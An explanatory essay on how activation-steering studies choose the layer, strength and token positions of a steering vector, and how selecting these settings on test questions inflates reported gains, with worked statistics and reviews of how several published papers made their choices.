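# Choosing the layer, strength and token positions of activation steering on the test set

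## What a steering study has to choose

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector (the steering vector) to the numbers the model computes internally, which shifts the output toward some behaviour, such as agreeing more with the user, refusing less often, or giving better answers to questions in Swahili. The researcher has to choose where in the network to add the vector, how strongly, and at which words of the text. Theory rarely settles these choices, so researchers usually try many combinations and keep the best. If they score the combinations on the same questions they use for the published result, the published gain tends to be too large.

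This matters to people who evaluate models' capabilities because steering is one form of elicitation, the attempt to make a model show its best performance rather than its default behaviour. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that a classifier judging answers from LLaMA-7B's internal activity was 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers the model generated. However, the classifier only had to sort true from false, where guessing already scores 50%.

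### Hidden states, layers and positions

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. These updates carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so by the upper layers the vector at the last word of a question can depend on the whole question. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every token that could come next.

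A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token prompt, and a steering method could in principle alter any of them. Below, "layer" means the depth at which the researcher adds the steering vector, and "position" means a token's place in the text.

### Building the vector and adding it

The commonest construction is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One of these asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Answer A accepts the change and answer B refuses it. The behaviour they wanted to control here was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, so A is the answer that shows it. The steps are:

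1. Make two copies of the question, and end one with the letter A and the other with the letter B.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the hidden state at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the hidden state of the B copy from that of the A copy.
4. Do the same for every other question in the set, always subtracting the answer that lacks the behaviour from the answer that shows it, and average the differences.

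In symbols, with N questions,

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for the two copies of question i. The subtraction cancels whatever the two copies have in common, which is nearly everything. The averaging dampens the peculiarities of single questions. (An earlier method by Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts; Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds to reduce the noise.) If the answer that shows the behaviour is as often B as A across the set, the plain difference between the two letters largely cancels as well.

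Real hidden states are too long to print, so this example uses only two numbers for each. Suppose the hidden states for the A copies of two questions are (3, 1) and (5, 2), and those for the B copies are (1, 1) and (2, 3). Subtracting B from A for each question gives (2, 0) and (3, −1), and their average, the steering vector, is (2.5, −0.5).

To steer, the researcher runs the model on new text and changes its hidden states at layer ℓ:

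h ← h + αv, at every position in a chosen set P

The coefficient α sets the strength of steering. With α = 2, a hidden state of (4, 4) becomes (9, 3), and the layers above ℓ compute from the altered values. A negative coefficient steers away from the behaviour, and a coefficient of zero gives the unsteered model, which serves as the baseline.

A coefficient means little by itself because it multiplies a vector whose length varies with the data and the layer. Some researchers first rescale the vector to length 1, but this still doesn't make coefficients comparable between setups. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered a model to produce examples of unfaithful answers, then trained detectors on the output. Using vectors of length 1, they got their best detector by adding a vector at every layer with a coefficient of 0.7. Steering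 at layer 6 alone with a coefficient of 9 produced a detector that was almost as good.

### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

The recipe involves two choices of token position that are easy to confuse. The readout positions are the tokens whose hidden states the researcher collects to build the vector. The injection positions, the set P in the formula, are the tokens whose hidden states the researcher later changes.

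Panickssery and colleagues read activations at one token, the answer letter, and added the steering vector at every token after the user's prompt. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, also read at the answer letter in their multiple-choice experiments, but they added the vector only at the opening bracket just before the letter the model must produce.

Free-form text has no answer letter, so the researcher has to choose which tokens to read from. Hundia and colleagues compared three options: the average over all tokens of a response, the last token of the response, and the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only the text and the tokens they read from. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and stayed readable. When they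 read from prompts that asked for the behaviour but contained no answer, the last token gave an average success rate of 0.476 over three models, and averaging over all the tokens gave 0.333. When the text also included an answer showing the behaviour, averaging did better, with 0.426 against 0.248 for the last token. So no readout rule is best in general, and a researcher who wants the best one has to try several on the text at hand. Each of these scores is the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so all of them are probably somewhat high, but every condition used the same grid and the differences are large.

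### Settings beyond the basic three

Layer, coefficient and injection positions are the minimum. Some methods add more.

Li and colleagues shifted the output of selected attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens, rather than whole hidden states. They selected the heads from which a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones. This method requires choosing K, the number of heads to alter, as well as the strength α. They had no theoretical argument for the best value of either and searched for both by experiment.

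Ye and colleagues let the layer they read from differ from the layer they added to, so they had two layers to choose. Deshpande and colleagues steered at every layer in their main experiments, which avoids choosing a single layer but is still a choice. Most methods use the same coefficient at every token they steer, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that varies the coefficient from token to token.

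Deshpande and colleagues listed 14 settings in a steering pipeline, including the number of prompt pairs, the rule for matching them, the method for extracting the vector and the length of the generated text. Token position appears twice, once for reading activations and once for adding the vector. They fixed most of the 14 in advance, which any such experiment must do to be feasible.

### How grids grow

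A configuration is one choice of layer, coefficient, token positions and any other settings. A study's grid is the set of configurations it tries, and the grid's size is the product of the number of options for each setting.

Hundia and colleagues tried layers 10 to 31 with coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which gives 22 × 5 = 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. They studied five behaviours in three models, so the multiple-choice experiments alone come to 1,650 runs. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, used steering to help models answer questions in another language after worked examples in English. They tried only six layers and four coefficients, but also four sets of injection positions: the worked examples, the single token at the boundary after them, the question, and the whole prompt. That gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 configurations,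 and they chose among them separately for each language.

The settings in a steering study interact. Choosing a layer first and then looking for a coefficient takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can misjudge the layers. When Deshpande and colleagues steered at one layer at a time, their best detector came from a coefficient of 9 at layer 6, of 15 at layer 17 and of 19, the largest they tried, at layer 25. A search for the best layer with the coefficient fixed at 9 would have underestimated layers 17 and 25. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but each added setting multiplies the number of runs. Hundia and colleagues' grid would have grown from 110 runs to 440 if they had crossed it with four injection schemes.

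### Three sets of data

A careful study divides its labelled examples into three sets that don't overlap. The researcher builds the vector from the training set, uses the validation set only to choose a configuration, and reports the score on the test set. For each multiple-choice behaviour, Hundia and colleagues used 300 questions for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

Some benchmarks do not come divided into three sets. One of the mathematics benchmarks that Kirtane and Huang used has only eight examples per language outside its test questions, and another has none, so they split each benchmark's test questions into three parts. Each question exists in every language, so they put all its versions in the same part. Otherwise, a question used to build a vector in French could have appeared in the German test.

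A researcher can pick the configuration by its score on the test set (test-set selection) or on examples disjoint from the test set (held-out selection). The grid, the vector and the model can be identical in both cases.

### One small study, run twice

Suppose a researcher wants to steer a model toward correct answers to arithmetic word problems. She uses a training set to build a vector at each of three layers, fixes the token positions where she adds it, and tries two coefficients per layer, which gives six configurations. She has 50 validation questions and 50 test questions, and the unsteered model answers 30 correctly in each set.

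Because the study is invented, we can specify the true effects of steering. Steering at layer 15 with either coefficient raises the model's long-run accuracy from 60% to 64%, and steering at the other layers has no effect. Any other variation in the scores comes from which questions happened to land in which set.

| Configuration | Right answers, validation (of 50) | Right answers, test (of 50) |
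|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30 | 30 |
| Layer 10, coefficient 1 | 31 | 32 |
| Layer 10, coefficient 3 | 33 | 30 |
| Layer 15, coefficient 1 | 34 | 31 |
| Layer 15, coefficient 3 | 32 | 36 |
| Layer 20, coefficient 1 | 29 | 31 |
| Layer 20, coefficient 3 | 30 | 27 |

In the first run she uses test-set selection. She scores all six configurations on the test questions, and layer 15 with coefficient 3 scores highest, with 36 right answers. She reports a 12-point gain in accuracy, from 60% to 72%.

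In the second run she uses held-out selection. She scores the six configurations on the validation questions, and layer 15 with coefficient 1 gets the most right, with 34. That is 8 points above the baseline, but she does not report that gain. She then runs only this configuration on the test questions, gets 31 right, and reports a gain of 2 points.

An apparent gain is the improvement over the unsteered model on the examples used to choose the configuration. It was 12 points in the first run and 8 points, which she did not report, in the second. A held-out gain is the improvement on examples that had no part in the choice. In the first run, the winning configuration got 32 validation questions right, a held-out gain of 4 points, though she never looked at it. In the second run, the held-out gain was 2 points. Inflation is the apparent gain minus the held-out gain, so it was 8 points in the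 first run and 6 in the second.

The true gain is 4 points. One held-out estimate matches it and the other is 2 points too low. With other questions they could have been too high, since a single answer in a set of 50 is worth 2 points. Held-out selection does not protect her from that kind of error. But picking the best-scoring configuration tends to overstate the gain on the questions used to pick it, because a configuration that happens to suit those questions is more likely to come first. The size of this bias depends on the number of configurations and the number of questions.

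Held-out selection also requires keeping the chosen setting after seeing the test results. Suppose she is disappointed by the 2 points, sees the 36 in the test column, and decides that coefficient 3 was the more sensible setting. She is then choosing on the test set, as she did in the first run.

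## Why the best of many settings overstates the gain

A configuration's measured gain is its true gain, meaning the gain it would show on an unlimited supply of similar questions, plus noise from the particular questions in the test set. If the configuration was fixed in advance, this noise averages out to zero over many possible test sets. Picking the highest scorer in a grid favors configurations whose noise happened to be positive, so the measured gain overstates the true gain on average.

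### The noise in a single gain

Suppose steering is useless. It changes some answers, but it spoils as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones. Give each question a value d of +1 if steering turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The measured gain on n questions is the average of these values:

measured gain = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

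Let c be the fraction of answers that steering flips between right and wrong. Half the flips go in each direction, so d is zero on average. Its square is 1 for a flipped answer and 0 otherwise, so the variance of d is c. Averaging over n questions divides the variance by n, which gives

standard deviation of the measured gain = √(c/n)

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a measured gain and the true one. If steering flips a fraction c = 0.2 of the answers, it flips about 10 on a 50-question test, and the standard deviation is √(0.2/50) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. On 500 questions it is 2.0 points.

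The noise also depends on how many answers a configuration flips. A coefficient that flips 20% of answers produces gains twice as noisy as one that flips 5%, so if both are useless, the stronger one is more likely to get the higher score by luck.

### The best of a hundred useless configurations

Suppose a researcher tries 100 useless configurations on 50 questions, and that their noise is, for now, independent. Each measured gain roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so each configuration has about a 2.3% chance of appearing to gain more than two standard deviations, or 12.6 points. The chance that all 100 stay below that mark is 0.977^100, or about 10%. There is therefore about a 90% chance that at least one useless configuration appears to gain more than 12.6 points.

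On average, the highest of 100 independent normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. The useless vector therefore appears to gain about 16 points on 50 questions and 5 points on 500. The same calculation for other grid sizes gives:

| Configurations tried | Average of the highest, in standard deviations | Apparent gain, 50 questions | Apparent gain, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
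| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 15.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 20.5 points | 6.5 points |

The normal approximation is rough at 50 questions, because only about ten answers flip and the gain can only change in steps of 2 points. A gain of 15.9 points is therefore about eight answers. The approximation is much better at 500 questions.

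The bias grows slowly with the size of the grid. Cutting the grid from 100 configurations to 10 removes about two fifths of the apparent gain, whereas enlarging the test set from 50 questions to 500 removes about two thirds.

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, simulated 1,000 web advertisements that all had the same true click rate of 50%, and showed each to 100 visitors. The standard deviation of one advertisement's measured rate is 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 1,000 measured rates should be about 16 points too high on average. He found an overestimate of more than 15 points.

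The general result comes from decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the bias and showed that a decision maker who always chooses the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for up to ten equally good options, including the 0.85 and 1.54 in the table above. Researchers in other fields found the same effect separately. Van Hasselt lists economics, reinforcement learning and auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

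### Configurations that resemble each other

In a real grid, the noise is correlated across settings. Steering at layer 15 and at layer 16 with the same coefficient probably flips many of the same answers, so if one setting's score is too high by chance, the other's is likely to be too high as well. The grid therefore gives fewer independent chances of a fluke than it has settings.

Smith and Winkler's example has two options of equal true value. Each estimate is either too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and the analyst picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the estimate for her pick is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time. The estimate for her pick is then right on average, because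 the two estimates are always equal.

For a whole grid, the simplest assumption is that every pair of configurations has the same correlation ρ. Write σ for the standard deviation of one measured gain. The noise in configuration j is then

noiseⱼ = σ(√ρ · S + √(1−ρ) · Eⱼ)

where S is a random draw that all configurations share and Eⱼ is a draw of configuration j's own, each with a standard deviation of 1. The shared part raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on which configuration comes first, and it averages out to zero. Selection acts only on the separate parts. The expected apparent gain from useless steering is therefore

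m × σ × √(1−ρ)

where m is the number of standard deviations from the table, 2.5 for 100 configurations. With ρ = 0.75, √(1−ρ) is 0.5, and the apparent gains fall by half, to about 8 points on 50 questions and 2.5 points on 500.

When steering is useless, the correlation ρ equals the share of one configuration's flips that the other also makes. This is because a flip can only turn the unsteered model's correct answer wrong or its wrong answer right, so two configurations that flip the same question always move the score in the same direction. If each configuration flips 20% of the answers, a correlation of 0.75 means that they both flip the same 15% of the answers.

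This also shows that full independence is unrealistic. If two configurations each flipped a random 20% of answers, their flips would overlap on about 4% of all answers, giving a correlation of about 0.2. The 16 points would then fall to about 14. A researcher who keeps the answers from every run can estimate ρ for her own grid by counting the overlaps.

Evidence from image recognition suggests that such overlap can be large. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from a large automated search over training settings on another image benchmark were also highly similar. Steering configurations share one model and often one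 vector, so I expect at least as much overlap between neighbouring settings, though a weak coefficient and a very strong one may have little in common.

Mania and colleagues tried to explain why years of reuse had done so little damage to popular benchmarks. One explanation they offer is the similarity between models, but the size of the test set matters too. They used 50,000 ImageNet images, and on that many examples the best of 100 independent useless configurations would appear to gain only half a point. Their reassuring result therefore doesn't carry over to a steering study with 50 or 500 questions.

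A researcher who looks at the scores and then tries new settings near the best one is searching adaptively, which can overstate the gain more than a grid fixed in advance. For k models and n test examples, the error for a fixed set of models grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n), but with an adaptive search it can reach √(k/n). That is the worst case, and replications of image benchmarks found far smaller errors. The table above applies only to fixed grids.

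### When one layer is clearly best

Picking the best configuration overstates the gain most when all of them are equally useless, as we have assumed so far. If one configuration is far better than the rest, it comes first regardless of luck, and its measured gain is right on average.

Suppose a researcher tries 100 configurations on 500 questions. One has a true gain of 12 points and the other 99 have no effect. The best of the 99 appears to gain about 5 points on average, while the good configuration's measured gain typically falls within 2 points of 12. The good configuration therefore almost always has the highest measured gain, and choosing the best result overstates the true gain by close to zero on average, even with 100 configurations.

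Less extreme cases fall in between. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the bias for three options whose true values are equally spaced. The table below converts these figures to three layers and 500 questions, where one standard deviation is 2 points.

| Spacing between true gains | Average inflation | Chance of choosing the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.7 points | 33% |
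| 2 points | 1.1 points | 73% |
| 4 points | 0.4 points | 92% |
| 6 points | 0.1 points | 98% |

The inflation depends on the spacing relative to the noise. On 50 questions, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, so a spacing of 6 points is slightly less than one standard deviation, and the inflation is about 3.5 points instead of 0.1.

Even when one layer is clearly best, several configurations at that layer may be equally good. If the researcher tries four coefficients there and all four work equally well, reporting the highest score still overstates the gain. On 500 questions, the overstatement is about 2 points if the noise in the four scores is independent, and about 1 point if the noise has a correlation of 0.75.

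### What the highest score estimates

Three quantities matter after a search:

- The apparent best score is the highest measured score in the grid.
- The true score of the chosen configuration is what that configuration would get on unlimited new questions.
- The true best score is what the best configuration in the grid would get on unlimited new questions, whether or not the researcher chose it.

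On average, the highest measured score in the grid is at least as high as the highest true score, which is at least as high as the true score of the chosen configuration. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The configuration with the highest true score is in the grid, so the highest measured score can't be lower than that configuration's measured score, which on average equals its true score. The chosen configuration is also in the grid, so its true score can't be above the highest true score.

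Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in experiments where a company tries several treatments and deploys the most successful. They split the total overestimate into two parts, which in the terms used here are:

apparent best − true score of choice = (apparent best − true best) + (true best − true score of choice)

They call the last term regret, the performance lost by picking the wrong option. Inflation measures the left-hand side on average, because a held-out test estimates the true score of the chosen configuration.

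For example, a researcher might test three layers with true gains of −2, 0 and 2 points on 500 questions. The highest measured gain would average 2.44 points, but she would sometimes pick a layer other than the best one, so the true gain of her choice would average only 1.36. The inflation is the difference, 1.08 points, of which 0.44 is the excess of the measured gain over the true best and 0.64 is regret, the shortfall of her choice from the true best. In the invented study with arithmetic problems, both coefficients at layer 15 had the same true accuracy, so the regret was zero.

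The overstatement is the gap between the chosen setting's measured score and its true score, which is easy to confuse with the gap between that measured score and the best setting's true score. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced figures in their original paper that came from an error in their simulation. For the case just described, the figure changed from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.54, or from 0.44 points to 1.08 on 500 questions. The original figure matches the gap to the best setting's true score, while the corrected one matches the gap to the chosen setting's true score.

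Held-out selection is also biased when used to estimate the true best score. Van Hasselt proved that it underestimates that score on average whenever it might choose an inferior option. He also cites proofs that, for normal distributions and many others, no estimator of the true best is unbiased in every case. The underestimate can be larger than the overestimate it replaces. In one of his experiments, which chose among polynomial curves to fit noisy data, the lowest achievable error was 4.34. Taking the best score made the error look 0.018 too low, while held-out selection, leaving out one data point at a time, made it look 0.190 too high. Part of that came from fitting the curves to less data, which doesn't happen when the steering vectors are already built.

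When every configuration is useless, they all have the same true score, so picking one over another loses nothing. Selecting on held-out data then gives an unbiased estimate of the gain, while taking the highest test score overstates it most.

### When a larger search makes the choice worse

Enlarging a grid can lower the true score of the chosen configuration, because a poor configuration added to the grid might get the highest measured score by luck. This can happen even though adding configurations never lowers the highest measured score or the highest true score in the grid.

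*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that, in conventional machine learning, the choice of settings can overfit. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned accidental features of its training examples, but the choice of settings can also exploit accidents in the examples used for choosing. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings step by step on each one. The error estimate that guided the tuning kept falling. The true error also fell at first, but it began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps.

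They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version had one sensitivity setting for all the input features, and the elaborate version had a separate one for each feature. With ideal settings, the elaborate version could never be worse, since making all its settings equal turns it into the simple one. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the elaborate version scored better on the criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its test error was higher (22.8% against 16.7%).

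Cawley and Talbot then measured how much reusing data for selection distorts the reported result, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. In one procedure, they chose the settings once, using all the data, and then estimated the error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. The test examples had therefore already influenced the settings. In the other procedure, they chose the settings again in each round, without that round's test examples. The first procedure gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them.

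These sizes don't transfer directly to steering, since Cawley and Talbot retrained a classifier in every round and tuned its settings continuously. But their experiments show that having only a few settings doesn't prevent an overstated gain. The risk depends on how noisy the selection score is. When they chose settings on 256 validation examples instead of 64, the choices clustered more tightly around the true optimum.

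### A baseline with only one try

A steering study reports the difference between the steered and unsteered models' scores. Usually, only the steered score is chosen as the highest of many, which biases it upward. The unsteered model has a single score, so subtracting it removes none of that bias from the reported gain.

Van Hasselt points out that when an algorithm with adjustable settings beats a baseline with its best result over many settings, it may not truly beat the baseline at any of them. An ordinary significance test on the winner doesn't solve this, because it assumes a single comparison. On 50 questions with c = 0.2, a gain of about 10.4 points passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. Among 100 useless configurations, about five will pass on average, and the researcher will report the one with the largest gain.

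Berman and colleagues discuss a similar situation in business, where a company tests new variants against a default it has already optimised. Most of the variants probably have no effect, because the default is already good. This is close to the worst case for overstating the gain. The same may be true of steering a model toward correct answers when its developers have already trained it heavily for accuracy.

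The comparison would be more even if the baseline had as many tries. A researcher could run 100 random vectors of matched length and keep the best one. If the random vectors flip about as many answers as the constructed ones, and overlap with each other about as much, luck raises both best scores by a similar amount and largely cancels in the difference.

The same bias can tilt a comparison between two steering methods toward the one with the larger grid. Suppose one method has 96 configurations, another has 3, and neither has any effect. If the noise is independent across configurations, the best of the 96 appears about 10 points better than the best of the 3 on 50 questions. If the noise has a correlation of 0.75 within each grid, the apparent gap is still about 5 points.

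## How published steering studies say they chose their settings

Researchers call test questions "held-out" when they didn't use them to build the steering vector, and also when they didn't use them to choose the configuration. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the researchers chose the configuration on the test set. All the studies described below built their vectors without the test questions, but they differ in how they chose the layer, the strength and the other settings.

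Nobody seems to have counted how often steering researchers use their test questions to choose settings. This section covers a hand-picked set of studies. Two introduced methods that later papers use for comparison, and the others are recent papers that describe their experiments in some detail. This sample therefore can't show how common each procedure is in steering research.

To compare the studies, it helps to ask what share of the reported questions also helped to choose the configuration. Choosing inflates the score only on the questions that took part in the choice, so on average

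inflation of the reported gain = f × inflation on the questions that took part

where f is that share. Test-set selection means that f is 1, and held-out selection means that f is 0.

### Choosing a layer on the test questions

Panickssery and colleagues studied seven behaviours in two versions of the Llama 2 model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they kept 50 multiple-choice questions out of the data used to build the steering vector. To find the best layer, they steered at every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on those 50 questions. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They then reported the effects of steering at layer 13 on the same questions, which means that the smaller model's layer was chosen on the test set.

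Choosing the layer on the test questions probably inflated the scores only modestly. They used one layer for all seven behaviours, so the choice rested on 350 questions rather than 50, and they did not search over coefficients or positions at the same time. If steering were useless and flipped a fifth of the answers, the best of the larger model's 40 layers would appear to gain about 5 points on 350 questions, even if the noise were independent between layers. In that model, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the probability of the answer showing the behaviour by about 17 points, averaged over the seven behaviours. The layer they used, layer 13, also wasn't usually the best one in that model, so its scores are less inflated by luck than the highest scores in the sweep would be.

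Using one layer for every behaviour also exposed a failure. In the larger model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. If the study had picked the best layer for each behaviour, it might have reported a small gain instead.

Panickssery and colleagues also tested open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. For six of the behaviours, they took held-out multiple-choice questions and removed the answer options, so they had probably used many of the same questions, with the options, to choose the layer. For sycophancy, they wrote new questions that they had not used to choose the layer. They first tried a wider range of coefficients, then narrowed it because large coefficients made the text worse. Narrowing the range for this reason is unlikely to have inflated the effect, because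 it favours readable text over a strong effect.

### What cross-validation protects

Li and colleagues reported results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method needs a ranking of the attention heads, a direction for each head, the number of heads K and the strength α. They chose K and α first, using a random sample of 81 questions. They found heads and directions on half of the sample and compared values of K and α on the other half, about 41 questions. They chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 after weighing several scores, including how far steering changed the model's normal output.

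For the results on the full benchmark, they used two-fold cross-validation:

1. Split the 817 questions into two halves.
2. In one half, train a classifier for each head on four fifths of the questions, and rank the heads by the classifiers' accuracy on the remaining fifth.
3. Compute the directions from all the questions in that half.
4. Steer the model with these heads and directions while it answers the questions in the other half.
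5. Swap the halves, repeat, and combine the two sets of answers.

This way, Li and colleagues never use a question to choose the heads or directions that the model uses to answer it. But they keep K and α fixed throughout, and the 81 questions they used in setting those values are among the 817. To avoid this overlap, they would have had to choose K and α again inside each half, much as Cawley and Talbot repeated their choice of settings in every round.

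The overlap is too small to matter much. About 41 of the 817 reported questions supplied the scores for choosing K and α, so f is about 5%. If the noise were independent, the best of 100 configurations with no real effect would appear to gain about 17 points on those 41 questions. That would inflate the gain on all 817 by 5% of 17 points, or about 0.9 points. Choosing on all 817 questions could have inflated it by about 4 points. The main score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, rose by about 12 points, from 30.5% to 42.3%.

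That comparison comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues tested several kinds of direction and searched for the best strength for each one separately. A random direction at its best strength raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. This control probably understates how much luck can raise the score, because the random direction hardly changed the model's output. It scored 0.02 on a standard measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved, compared with 0.27 for the constructed direction.

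### Three papers with unclear procedures

*Sweeps "consistent with previous studies".* In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) described AUSteer, which alters at most 100 individual numbers inside the model instead of whole vectors. Its two settings are how many numbers to alter and an overall strength. They searched both from 1 to 100 for each task and ran the same kind of search for competing methods.

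Feng and colleagues described a full sweep as consistent with previous studies, citing Li and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues among others. Those two groups chose their settings on different kinds of data, one on a small sample of the benchmark and the other on all its test questions, so the citations don't show which kind Feng and colleagues used. Their table of datasets lists up to 1,000 pairs of examples per task for building the intervention and 200 to 3,270 test items, but no validation set. For researchers with little computing power, they recommended a quick search on 50 to 100 validation examples, which gave similar results in their own trial. This suggests that the full sweep used more data than that, but they did not say which data.

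One of Feng and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with choosing every setting on the test set. On the 300 test items of SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the unsteered Llama 2 model scored 36.0%. Panickssery and colleagues' method, run for comparison, scored 34.3%. Choosing the setting with the best test score would be unlikely to give a result below the unsteered model's, because a weak enough coefficient leaves nearly all the answers unchanged. Either the search for that method used other data, or it covered only fairly strong settings.

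Whether the sweep used the test items matters more for some of AUSteer's results than for others. Its best score on SVAMP with the same model was 37.7%, a gain of 1.7 points. If the sweep did use the test items, luck alone could produce a larger gain. On 300 questions, the best of 100 useless configurations would appear to gain about 6.5 points if their noise were independent, or about 3 points if it had a correlation of 0.75. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with 500 test items, AUSteer raised the same model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, which is well beyond what luck would produce.

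Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed models to hide their mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They swept all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and all 64 layers of a Qwen model on "a small test set". They compared three steering methods at five or seven strengths each, steering either all tokens or only those of the response. For each method and set of positions, this gives 400 or 560 configurations in the Llama model.

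Herbster and colleagues used another language model to score each response for the desired trait and for coherence. From the sweep, they picked the configuration with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence. They described a training set of 50 scenarios or prompts for each trait, and a test set of 112 scenarios for honesty and 40 prompts for compassion. When discussing the cost of the search, they wrote that the sweep "can use a small test set", because the differences between layers are much larger than the noise. This suggests that they swept on the test prompts, but they may have meant any small set of trial prompts.

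Most of the effect would remain even in the worst case. In the Llama model, the dishonest instructions reduced the honesty score to 24 out of 100, and steering at all tokens raised it to between 62 and 77, depending on the method. Each steered score has an uncertainty of about 3 points, so the best of roughly 500 useless configurations with independent noise would score about three standard deviations, or 9 points, too high. The smallest of the three gains is 38 points. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because two of them scored 75 and 77, and the one that scored 77 had more candidate strengths.

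*An undescribed held-out set.* In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered a small reasoning model away from checking its own work too much. They built on SEAL, an earlier method that finds self-checking passages by looking for words such as "wait" and builds a vector from them. To filter these passages, they re-ran the model ten times from the start of each one and kept it only if the model began to check itself again in at least eight runs. They built the vector from 100 training problems and reported accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

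Zhuang and colleagues chose their settings in different ways:

- They selected the coefficient, −100, on a held-out set that they did not describe. They also printed a sweep over coefficients on the 500 test problems, in which −100 came first as well.
- They chose the 80% threshold from a sweep on the 500 test problems, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. They then kept it fixed for the main results, on the same problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens.
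- They also removed from the vector four directions that carry information about the question itself. They chose the number four by analysing the 100 training problems.

The problems used to set the threshold therefore clearly overlap with the test set, although the reported answers come from new runs because the limit was longer. The two statements about the coefficient are compatible, because the researchers could have chosen −100 on separate problems and then run the sweep on MATH-500 to show how accuracy depends on the coefficient.

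The choice of threshold probably accounts for little of the gain over the unsteered model. The steered model's accuracy was 17.6 points higher than the unsteered model's and 5.0 points higher than SEAL's. Each passage was re-run ten times, so there were only about ten different thresholds to try. With independent noise on 500 questions, the best of ten useless settings appears to gain about 3 points by chance, which is a large part of the 5.0-point lead over SEAL but a small part of the 17.6-point gain.

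A control experiment provides some evidence that the filtered vector's lead over SEAL didn't come only from picking the best threshold. Zhuang and colleagues built five vectors, each from as many randomly picked passages as had passed the filter. On average, these vectors did no better than SEAL, and the filtered vector scored 3.1 standard deviations above their mean. Picking the best of ten equally good thresholds would give an average lead of only about 1.5 standard deviations. But the standard deviation is uncertain because it was estimated from only five vectors.

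All three groups have released code. If the released scripts include the search as well as the final settings, a reader who needs a definite answer could check which files the sweeps load.

### Choosing on a validation set

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, described a procedure that runs automatically on any labelled dataset. They split each dataset into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1. In one version, they ran the unsteered model on the training questions and built the vector from the difference between the activations for the correct answers and those for the model's wrong answers. They then searched for the best layer and strength on the validation set and measured the gain on the test set, so f is 0.

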